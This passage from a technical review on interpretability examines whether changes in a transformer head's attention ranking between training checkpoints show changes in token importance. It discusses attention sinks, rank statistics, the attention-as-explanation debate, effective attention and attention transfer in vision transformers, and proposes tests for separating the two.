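The study doesn't report ranks, but these averages limit what the ranks can be. A token with more than half the attention must rank first. At step 3,000, the name's weight averages 0.849, so it must exceed one half in at least 2 × 0.849 − 1 = 70% of prompts. At step 2,000, the name's weight averages only 0.0088. The most attended of 14 tokens must have a weight of at least 1/14, which the name can reach in at most 14 × 0.0088 = 12% of prompts. For prompts as long as the example, the most attended token therefore changed in at least 57% of cases between the two steps, and the top-1 overlap was at most 0.43.

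In a long text, a full-list coefficient can almost miss such a change. If one of n tokens rises from last place to first and the others keep their order, Kendall's τ is

τ = 1 − 4/n

That is 0.71 for 14 tokens but 0.996 for 1,000.

In Pythia-410M, attention to the name later fell by more than half, even though the head's direct suppression of that name grew more than eightfold. The average attention weight on the name fell to 0.336, so it may no longer rank first in many prompts.

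### Sudden and gradual changes

The attention weight in Pythia-160M rose from 0.009 to 0.849 between two checkpoints 1,000 steps apart. That gap is too wide to show whether the weight jumped or climbed steadily. *Phase Transitions in Attention* gives a theoretical reason to expect a jump in some heads. It analyzes a one-layer model that must output the previous token at each position, and describes attention as a mixture of uniform attention over all tokens and attention to the previous token only.

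With little training data, the most probable solution under softmax attention spreads attention almost evenly. A second solution, closer to the copying pattern, becomes equally probable at about 300 training examples and more probable beyond that, so the most probable attention pattern changes abruptly. In linear attention, which omits the softmax, the copying pattern grows smoothly. Experiments with ordinary training matched the theory. However, the transition happens as the amount of training data increases, not as one run progresses, so it applies to checkpoints only by analogy.

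Rankings can make a smooth change look sudden. In the idealized mixture, any positive amount of the copying pattern ranks the previous token first. Random differences between logits delay this only briefly. Suppose 1,000 logits vary with a standard deviation of 0.4 and training gradually raises the logit of the previous token. When that logit leads the others by 0.5 on average, the previous token ranks first about 3% of the time. When the lead is 2, it ranks first about 95% of the time, but its typical attention weight has risen only from about 0.2% to 0.7%. A sharp change in top-1 overlap is therefore not evidence of a phase transition unless the attention weights also jump.

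### When an attention sink forms

Kim, Shin and Park (2026), in *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes*, trained a model with the Pythia-410M architecture on 15 billion tokens and tracked attention to the first token. This attention rose sharply in the middle and later layers. At the end of training, the first token received an average of 0.084 of the attention over all layers and query positions, compared with 0.013 in a matched model whose attention outputs pass through a learned gate.

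Even attention also gives early tokens a larger share, and the first token would receive 0.0133 on average in the 512-token test texts. The gated model was therefore at the level of even attention, and the ordinary model was at about six times that level.

A sink that forms between two checkpoints affects the statistics very differently. For example, a query might attend almost evenly to 1,000 visible tokens. The first token then rises from rank 500 to rank 1, as one token did in the earlier 1,000-token example, but here it also receives half the attention. All other logits stay the same.

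| Statistic | Result |
|---|---|
| Top-1 overlap | 0 |
| Top-10 overlap | 0.90 |
| Kendall's τ | 0.998 |
| Pearson correlation of the weights | about 0 |
| Entropy | falls from 6.8 to 4.1 nats |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence | 0.21 nats |

Top-1 overlap and Pearson correlation suggest a complete change, while τ suggests almost none. The 999 tokens other than the sink keep exactly the same ranking.

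Top-1 overlap also can't distinguish a new sink from a head that has learned to find a repeated name, because the top token changes in both cases. Recording the position of the new top token separates them, since a first-token sink is at the same position in every text, while the position of a repeated name varies.

Excluding only the first token may leave other sinks in the ranking. In one test by Kim and colleagues, the first token was an ungated model's strongest sink in 58% of cases when the text had no end-of-text marker. When they inserted a marker halfway through, that marker was the strongest sink in 91% of cases. Of the sinks they selected beyond the first position, 43% to 45% were delimiters such as full stops, commas and line breaks.

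### Milestones defined by behaviour

The training loss may not show when an ability appears. In Pythia-160M, the loss on a fixed sample of text fell steadily from 3.73 at step 1,000 to 2.68 at step 10,000, even though the model's accuracy at choosing between the two names fell below chance and then recovered. Dahiya and Blondin therefore defined their checkpoints by accuracy. The "floor" is the checkpoint with the lowest accuracy, and "recovery" is the first later checkpoint above 50%. They chose the floor with one set of names and confirmed it with another, which guards against picking a checkpoint that scored low by chance.

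Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, used a threshold instead. They trained small models for 2,000 steps, saved a checkpoint every 100 steps, and tested them on pairs of sentences such as "Raymond is selling this sketch" and "Raymond is selling this sketches". A model is correct when it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability. The researchers divided the pairs by whether the key phrase, here "this sketch" or "this sketches", appeared word for word in the training text.

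Accuracy usually reached 80% later on the unseen phrases than on the seen ones. The delay was 100 to 900 steps in the five grammatical patterns analyzed, and random splits of the same sizes rarely produced such long delays. The "before" checkpoint was always step 100, and the "after" checkpoint was the first at which accuracy on unseen phrases reached 80%. The median "after" checkpoint over three training runs was between steps 600 and 1,100, depending on the pattern.

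This is a good template for a ranking study because the choice of checkpoints does not depend on attention. However, the timing of the milestone still depends on the accuracy threshold. For sentences beginning with "There is", one run reached 70% at step 800 and 80% at step 1,400, and never reached 85%. For one type of subject-verb agreement, accuracy passed 70%, 75% and 80% at the same checkpoint, step 600, so that milestone is much easier to date.

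Starting the comparison at step 100 also mixes the delayed improvement with everything else the model learned after that step. A narrower comparison would start when accuracy reaches 80% on seen phrases and end when it reaches 80% on unseen phrases, with nearby checkpoints as a baseline.

### Heads chosen because they changed most

Muckatira and colleagues measured the attention weight from the word that makes a sentence grammatical or ungrammatical to the earlier word it depends on, such as from "sketch" to "this". Their summary lists the head with the largest increase for each grammatical pattern, and these increases range from 0.35 to 0.81. Their example attention maps show the same heads and give the impression that attention shifted towards the relevant word.

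The results across all 64 heads are more mixed. For the "There is" sentences, attention to the relevant word fell in about three quarters of the heads. The largest increase was 0.61 and the largest decrease was 0.76. The head with the largest decrease must have started with a weight of at least 0.76, so not all attention was close to even at step 100.

The largest of 64 changes will usually look large even if the milestone has no special effect. The changes for these sentences averaged about −0.17, with a standard deviation of about 0.25. The largest of 64 random draws from a normal distribution with that mean and standard deviation would average about 0.4. The observed increase of 0.61 is larger, but a reader who sees only that head can't judge how unusual it is.

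Testing the chosen head on new sentences would not fully solve this problem, because the same training run produced the change. It is fairer to compare the head's increase with the largest increase among all 64 heads between two checkpoints that are the same distance apart but have no milestone between them. This comparison can be repeated over several runs without matching individual heads across them, because each run contributes its own largest increase.

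Choosing heads by their effect at the end of training, as Dahiya and Blondin did for the suppressing head, creates a different bias because it favours heads that grew in importance and overlooks those that mattered early and then faded. They partly avoided this by also selecting heads at the floor, where 21 of Pythia-160M's 144 heads worsened the model's choice of name. A ranking study could likewise select heads separately at each checkpoint and follow both groups through the transition.

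## Whether a changed attention ranking means changed token importance

A rank comparison can show that a head now attends most to a different token. To conclude that a different token now matters most, a researcher must also assume that ranking tokens by attention gives much the same order as ranking them by their effect on the output. Counting token pairs shows how closely the two orders must agree for that conclusion to hold.

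Let d_A be the share of token pairs that flip in the attention ranking across the milestone, and d_I the share that flip in the importance ranking. Let e₁ and e₂ be the shares of pairs that attention and importance put in opposite orders at the earlier and the later checkpoint. If a pair flips in one ranking but not in the other, attention and importance must disagree about it at exactly one checkpoint. Without ties, therefore,

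|d_I − d_A| ≤ e₁ + e₂

If Kendall's τ between attention and importance is 0.9 at both checkpoints, e₁ and e₂ are each 5%. A milestone that flips 15% of pairs in the attention ranking then flips between 5% and 25% of pairs in the importance ranking. If τ is only 0.4 at both checkpoints, e₁ and e₂ are each 30%, and the same 15% could accompany flips in anywhere from 0% to 75% of the importance pairs. Even if the attention ranking didn't change, up to 60% of the importance pairs could flip.

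These are worst cases. If the attention and importance rankings order the same pairs of tokens differently at both checkpoints, then any pair that flips in one ranking also flips in the other, however many pairs they order differently. Attention could therefore track changes in importance well even if it measures importance badly at any one time. But a milestone can change which pairs the two rankings order differently.

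### The dispute over attention as explanation

In 2019, Jain and Wallace measured how well the ranking of words by attention agrees with their ranking by importance. Theirs is still the best-known test of the assumption that the two agree, but the results are dated because they studied small recurrent networks with a single attention layer. They used two importance scores. One was the gradient of the output with respect to each word, with the attention weights held fixed. The other, called leave-one-out, was the change in the predicted probabilities after deleting the word.

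The table gives their average Kendall's τ, as a range where results differ between classes. The averaging network processes each word separately before attention combines them, while the recurrent network processes the text in both directions and mixes information from neighbouring words.

| Dataset | Attention and gradient, recurrent | Attention and leave-one-out, recurrent | Attention and gradient, averaging |
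|---|---|---|---|
| SST film-review sentences | 0.38–0.40 | 0.33–0.34 | 0.69 |
| IMDB film reviews | 0.37 | 0.30–0.31 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Hockey and baseball posts | 0.08–0.13 | 0.05–0.14 | 0.65–0.66 |
| AG News | 0.35–0.42 | 0.32–0.35 | 0.75–0.77 |
| Diabetes records | 0.38–0.47 | 0.38–0.44 | 0.68 |
| Anemia records | 0.42–0.43 | 0.42–0.44 | 0.81 |
| CNN question answering | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| SNLI sentence pairs | 0.36–0.42 | 0.43–0.44 | 0.53–0.59 |

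For most of the recurrent networks, attention and importance scores put at least 30% of word pairs in opposite orders. Noise among unimportant words could explain part of this. Jain and Wallace argued that such noise should also weaken the agreement between gradient and leave-one-out scores, yet those two generally agreed with each other much better than either did with attention. They left open the possibility that attention identifies the few most important words well and ranks only the less important ones poorly.

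They also changed the attention weights while keeping everything else in the network fixed. Randomly shuffling the weights often barely changed the prediction, even when one word had received a large share. For one negative film review, shuffling changed the predicted probability by a median of 0.006. They then searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but left the prediction almost unchanged. The Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two sets of weights was often near its maximum of 0.69. The main exception was the data on patients with diabetes.

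Wiegreffe and Pinter accepted the correlations but disputed the experiments with altered weights. No trained model had produced those weights, and the search had chosen them separately for each text. An average IMDB review has 179 tokens, so many sets of 179 weights can give the same single prediction. They also objected that some of the tasks hardly needed attention. Fixing attention at uniform weights lowered the F1 score, an accuracy measure between 0 and 1, by only 0.004 on AG News and 0.008 on the sports posts.

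They then tested whether learned attention weights were useful to another model. They trained a simple network that processed each word separately and combined the words using weights supplied from outside. The adversarial weights came from complete models trained to imitate an ordinary model's predictions while assigning different attention weights.

| Dataset | F1 with uniform weights | F1 with ordinary learned weights | F1 with adversarial weights |
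|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.404 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Anemia | 0.873 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| SST | 0.812 | 0.824 | 0.592 |
| IMDB | 0.863 | 0.905 | 0.700 |

On three of the four datasets, the ordinary weights were much more useful than the adversarial ones, so they carried information about which words mattered. But milder adversarial models matched the ordinary models' F1 scores on all four datasets, even though the average divergence between their attention weights was 0.4 or more. These pairs resemble two checkpoints with very different attention and nearly the same predictions.

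The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter distinguish a plausible explanation, which makes sense to a person, from a faithful one, which describes how the model reached its output. Attention can support a plausible explanation without guaranteeing a faithful one. A claim that token importance changed at a milestone needs a faithful measure, and both papers give reasons not to assume that attention is one in recurrent networks.

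### Newer tests on language models

*Contribution Weights* (2026) runs a more relevant test on large language models. It removes tokens that rank high or low on different scores and measures how much the language-modelling loss changes. A good score should put the tokens whose removal raises the loss most at the top and dispensable tokens at the bottom. The paper's own geometric score did this more reliably than attention-based scores on both mathematics problems and educational web text. DeepSeek-7B was a partial exception on the web text, where attention behaved differently at first when the researchers removed high-ranking tokens.

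This shows that attention is not the best available ranking, but a weaker ranking can still contain useful information. The experiment also compares scores within each model rather than across checkpoints, so it does not show whether changes in attention rank predict changes in importance.

*When Does Routing Become Interpretable?* (2026) studies models whose layers use attention-like weights to choose among the outputs of earlier parts of the network. In the feed-forward layers, the source with the largest weight received 60% of the total, and removing it lowered the log-probability of the correct answer by 1.25. The original token embeddings received less than half as much weight, but removing them lowered it by 6.38. The comparison with token rankings is only an analogy because these weights rank parts of the network, but it shows that removing the source with the largest weight can have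 a smaller effect than removing one with less weight.

### Value vectors can reverse the order

The trophy and suitcase example showed that a shrinking value vector can reverse two tokens' contributions without changing their attention ranking. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed ranking tokens by the length of their contribution to a head's output,

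cⱼ = aⱼ ‖f(xⱼ)‖

where f(xⱼ) is the token's value vector after the head's output matrix has transformed it. In the table, two tokens start with vectors of equal length. The last two rows show alternative outcomes of a milestone.

| | Weights of A and B | Vector lengths of A and B | Contributions of A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.60, 0.40 | 2, 2 | 1.2, 0.8 |
| After, A's vector shrinks | 0.60, 0.40 | 1, 2 | 0.6, 0.8 |
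| After, weights swap and A's vector grows | 0.40, 0.60 | 4, 2 | 1.6, 1.2 |

The first outcome follows the trophy example. In the second, the attention ranking flips and the contribution ranking stays the same.

Kobayashi and colleagues found that vector lengths within a BERT head typically varied by about 22% around their average. If one token's vector is 22% longer than average and another's is 22% shorter, the second token needs 1.56 times the weight to contribute equally. Differences of this size could reverse the order of two tokens with similar weights, but not of two tokens far apart in the ranking.

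For the separator that marks the end of each passage, attention weight and vector length had a Spearman correlation of −0.69, so high attention tended to go with short vectors. The correlation was −0.25 for commas and full stops and −0.06 for most other tokens. Common words also had shorter vectors in BERT, although they did not consistently receive less attention. Attention is therefore particularly likely to be a poor guide to contribution in comparisons that include separators and punctuation.

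Even the contribution length is only one definition of importance. Suppose an experimenter hides token j from a head, and the softmax divides its share among the remaining tokens. If y is the head's original output and vⱼ is the token's value vector, the new output is (y − aⱼvⱼ)/(1 − aⱼ), and it differs from the old one by

aⱼ/(1 − aⱼ) × ‖y − vⱼ‖

Hiding a token does not change a head's output if the token's value vector equals that output, however much attention the token receives. An attention sink with a weight of 0.9 and a value vector of zero contributes nothing to the output, but hiding it makes the output ten times as long, because the other tokens' weights all grow tenfold. Removing only the sink's contribution, by setting its value vector to zero, would change nothing. A study of importance therefore has to state whether it hides a token or only removes its contribution.

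Some recent work multiplies value-weighted attention by the result of an intervention. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Structure-Aware Numerical Reasoning in LLaMA 3.1 8B* (2026) defines the importance of token t, for a given head, as

TIₜ = (1/N) Σₙ λₙ aₙₜ ‖vₙₜ‖

Here λₙ is the change in the predicted probability of a label when the researchers insert the head's output from another version of input n. The formula averages over N inputs. The intervention shows which heads affect the answer, but λₙ is the same for every token within one head and one input, so when λₙ is positive, the tokens' order still depends only on attention weight and vector length. Testing that order requires interventions on individual tokens.

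### Different weights can give the same output

Different attention weights can also produce exactly the same head output. Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) proved in *On Identifiability in Transformers* that this is generally possible when a text has more tokens than the value vectors have dimensions.

For example, the table shows a head with one-dimensional values. Its three tokens have the values 0, 1 and 2, and both sets of weights give an output of 1.1.

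| Token | Value | First weights | Second weights | Effect of hiding the token, first weights | Effect of hiding the token, second weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.275 | 0.592 |
| B | 1 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.100 | 0.025 |
| C | 2 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.386 | 0.736 |

Token B falls from first to last by attention, and Kendall's τ between the two attention rankings is −0.33. The output stays the same, and ranking the tokens by the effect of hiding each one still gives C, A, B. If a milestone changed the weights in this way, a rank comparison would show a large reordering that affected nothing downstream.

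Longer texts allow more such changes. With n tokens and value vectors of dimension d, the weights can change in at least n − d − 1 independent directions without affecting the output or the sum of the weights. For 128 tokens in a BERT head with 64 dimensions, that is at least 63 directions. The weights must stay positive, so a head that gives nearly all its attention to one token has little room for such changes.

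Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues pointed out in *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) that the proof does not account for how a head produces its weights. The logits come from products of queries and keys, so the rank of the logit matrix for all query positions cannot exceed the key dimension. For film reviews of 66 to 128 tokens, they constructed 1,000 alternative sets of weights per review, and none satisfied this limit for a head with 64-dimensional keys. Real heads therefore have fewer alternatives than the original proof suggests, though the weights are still not unique in general.

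This correction matters less for a ranking from a single query position, because the rank limit constrains all the rows of the attention table together. If training can change the keys freely, any single row fits within the limit.

Brunner and colleagues also proposed a remedy called effective attention, which subtracts the part of the weights that the value vectors cancel out:

A_effective = A − (projection of A onto the left null space of V)

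A is the table of attention weights and V is the table of value vectors. The left null space of V contains every weighting of the tokens that makes their value vectors add up to zero. In the example, both sets of weights have the same effective attention, 0 for token A, 0.22 for token B and 0.44 for token C, so the apparent reordering disappears. Effective attention removes differences that can't affect the output, but it does not measure importance, since it ranks token A last even though hiding token A has a larger effect than hiding token B.

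In *Effective Attention Sheds Light On Interpretability*, Sun and Marasović (2021) compared BERT's ordinary attention with its effective attention, which excludes the part that the value vectors cancel. The two were identical for texts of up to 64 tokens, and their correlation fell as texts grew longer. Sun and Marasović used effective attention to repeat Kovaleva and colleagues' comparison of layers before and after fine-tuning, and again found that the last two layers changed most. That result is therefore not just due to attention changes that the value vectors cancel. However, it concerns whole layers, and the two kinds of attention could still rank individual tokens differently. On a paraphrase task, the estimated share of attention patterns dominated by vertical stripes, which mostly reflect attention to separators, was 31.8% with ordinary attention and 13.0% with effective attention.

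To compare checkpoints using effective attention, researchers must calculate it separately for each head and text at both checkpoints, because the value vectors also change. In Sun and Marasović's tests, calculating effective attention roughly doubled the evaluation time. Effective weights can be negative, so researchers must decide in advance whether to rank them by signed value or by absolute value.

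### Later layers attend to mixtures of tokens

Attention in the first layer is to individual tokens, but in later layers each position already contains information from many others. Brunner and colleagues estimated this mixing in BERT by measuring how sensitive each position's representation was to every input token. The median contribution of a position's own token was 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the twelfth. In the last two layers, another token contributed the most at 30% of positions.

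Positions keep some of their identity. The texts averaged 58 tokens, so 10.7% is still about six times an even share. A simple linear transformation could also identify the original token at 93% of positions in the last layer. But being able to identify a token does not show that a later head uses its meaning.

Training can change token importance without changing which positions a late head attends to. Suppose the head attends most to "because" at both checkpoints, but after the milestone, an earlier layer copies information about "trophy" to that position. The attention ranking stays the same while "trophy" becomes more important. The ranking can also change while token importance stays the same, if the information moves to another position and the head attends to that position instead.

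Jain and Wallace found that attention agreed with gradients much more closely in their averaging network than in their recurrent one, which fits this account. Transformers also mix information across tokens, so attention rankings from late layers need more supporting evidence than rankings from the first layer.

### Attention transfer in vision transformers

The strongest evidence that attention patterns matter comes from vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and treat each patch as a token. Li, Tian and colleagues (2024) tested how much of the benefit of pretraining comes from attention alone in *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Attention Transfer for Vision Transformers*. They started a new model from random parameters and gave it the attention weights that a pretrained model computed for each image. The new model had to learn everything else from the labelled images.

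| Training method | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|
| From scratch, no pretrained model | 83.0% |
| Attention copied from a random, untrained model | 72.7% |
| Attention copied from the pretrained model | 85.1% |
| Attention copied from the fine-tuned model | 85.6% |
| New model trained to imitate the pretrained attention | 85.7% |
| Fine-tuning all pretrained parameters | 85.7% |

Copying the pretrained attention recovered 2.1 of the 2.7 percentage points that pretraining added, or 78%. The result with the untrained model shows that fixed attention does not help by itself. The new model's internal features also differed from the fine-tuned model's about as much as those of a model trained from scratch did, so training had not simply recreated the original.

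The most useful comparison for studying milestones is between the two copied models, where attention from after fine-tuning gave an accuracy only 0.5 points higher than attention from before it. Most of the benefit therefore did not depend on how fine-tuning changed the attention patterns. The accuracy difference does not measure how many tokens changed rank, because Li and colleagues did not compare rankings, and the new model could adapt its other parameters to either pattern.

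The benefit was smaller when the pretraining images differed from those in the final task. After pretraining on COCO, another image collection, models with copied attention reached 83.1% on ImageNet, barely above training from scratch, while fine-tuning reached 85.2%. On the iNaturalist 2018 collection of plants and animals, copying raised accuracy from 64.3% to 71.8%, but fine-tuning reached 79.9%. In a smaller version of the model, copying gave 82.0%, slightly less than the 82.5% from scratch.

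Even the best result concerns complete sets of attention weights across all layers and heads. It shows that where information flows affects what a model can learn, but not that the patch a given head attends to most is the most important one. The weights also reflect both the order of the patches and the sharpness of attention, so the experiment can't isolate how much of the benefit comes from the order. Language models may also behave differently.

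### Tests that connect attention and importance

Researchers can test whether a change in ranking reflects a change in importance by hiding or replacing each selected token at both checkpoints and recording the change in the log-probability of the same reference answer. For each text, they would select the tokens that rose most, those that fell most, and control tokens that hardly moved but had similar initial ranks and positions.

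The controls are necessary because a milestone can make a model more sensitive to every token. Suppose hiding a token that rose in rank lowers the answer's log-probability by 0.1 before the milestone and 0.5 after it, while hiding the controls lowers it by 0.2 before and 0.5 after. The effect grew by 0.4 for the risen token and 0.3 for the controls, so only 0.1 of the growth is associated with the change in rank. Deleting a token also shifts all later positions, so replacing it with a neutral token is usually better. Hiding redundant tokens one at a time can miss their importance, because the model can still read the others.

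Another test is to run one checkpoint with the other's attention weights. If the later model gives the same answers with the earlier model's attention weights, its behaviour on those texts does not depend on the change in attention. If its answers change, the result is harder to interpret, because the later model's other parameters never trained with those attention weights. Substituting attention weights from a nearby checkpoint on the same side of the milestone controls for this mismatch. Exchanging one head or layer at a time also helps.

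This exchange can also separate the effects of reordering and sharpening. Suppose the later checkpoint gives tokens A, B and C weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, while the earlier one ranked them B, A, C. The researcher keeps the later weights but assigns them in the earlier order, giving 0.2 to A, 0.7 to B and 0.1 to C. The entropy of the weights stays the same, so any effect on the output comes from the order. If restoring the earlier order also restores the earlier effects of hiding each token, the reordering probably caused the change in importance.

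Comparing gradient or leave-one-out rankings at both checkpoints takes less compute. Researchers should correlate each token's change in attention rank with its change in importance rank, because attention and importance can have similar values of τ across the milestone even when different tokens move. With four tokens, for example, attention could swap the top two while importance swaps the bottom two. Both rankings would have a τ of 0.67, but no pair would have flipped in both. Researchers should also let the gradient pass through the attention weights, unlike Jain and Wallace, or it will miss a token's influence on where the model attends.

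The importance ranking needs its own baseline disagreement, because gradients and deletion effects also vary between training runs. In the table, a ranking is "changed" if it changed more than its own baseline, and "stable" otherwise.

| Attention ranking | Measured importance | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | The head still attends to the same tokens, and they still matter to a similar degree relative to one another. This supports a claim of stable importance for the texts tested, but does not prove that this head is responsible for it. |
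| Stable | Changed | The cause probably lies in the value vectors, the sharpness of attention, other heads, or the information that reaches each position. Attention rank alone would have missed the change. |
| Changed | Stable | The reordering may involve tokens with little influence, tokens that carry the same information, or weight changes that the value vectors cancel. Other heads may also compensate. Running the later model with the earlier order should change its output little. |
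| Changed | Changed | The change in attention may have altered token importance, but only if the same tokens moved in the same direction in both rankings. Restoring the earlier attention order should then move importance back towards its earlier ranking. |
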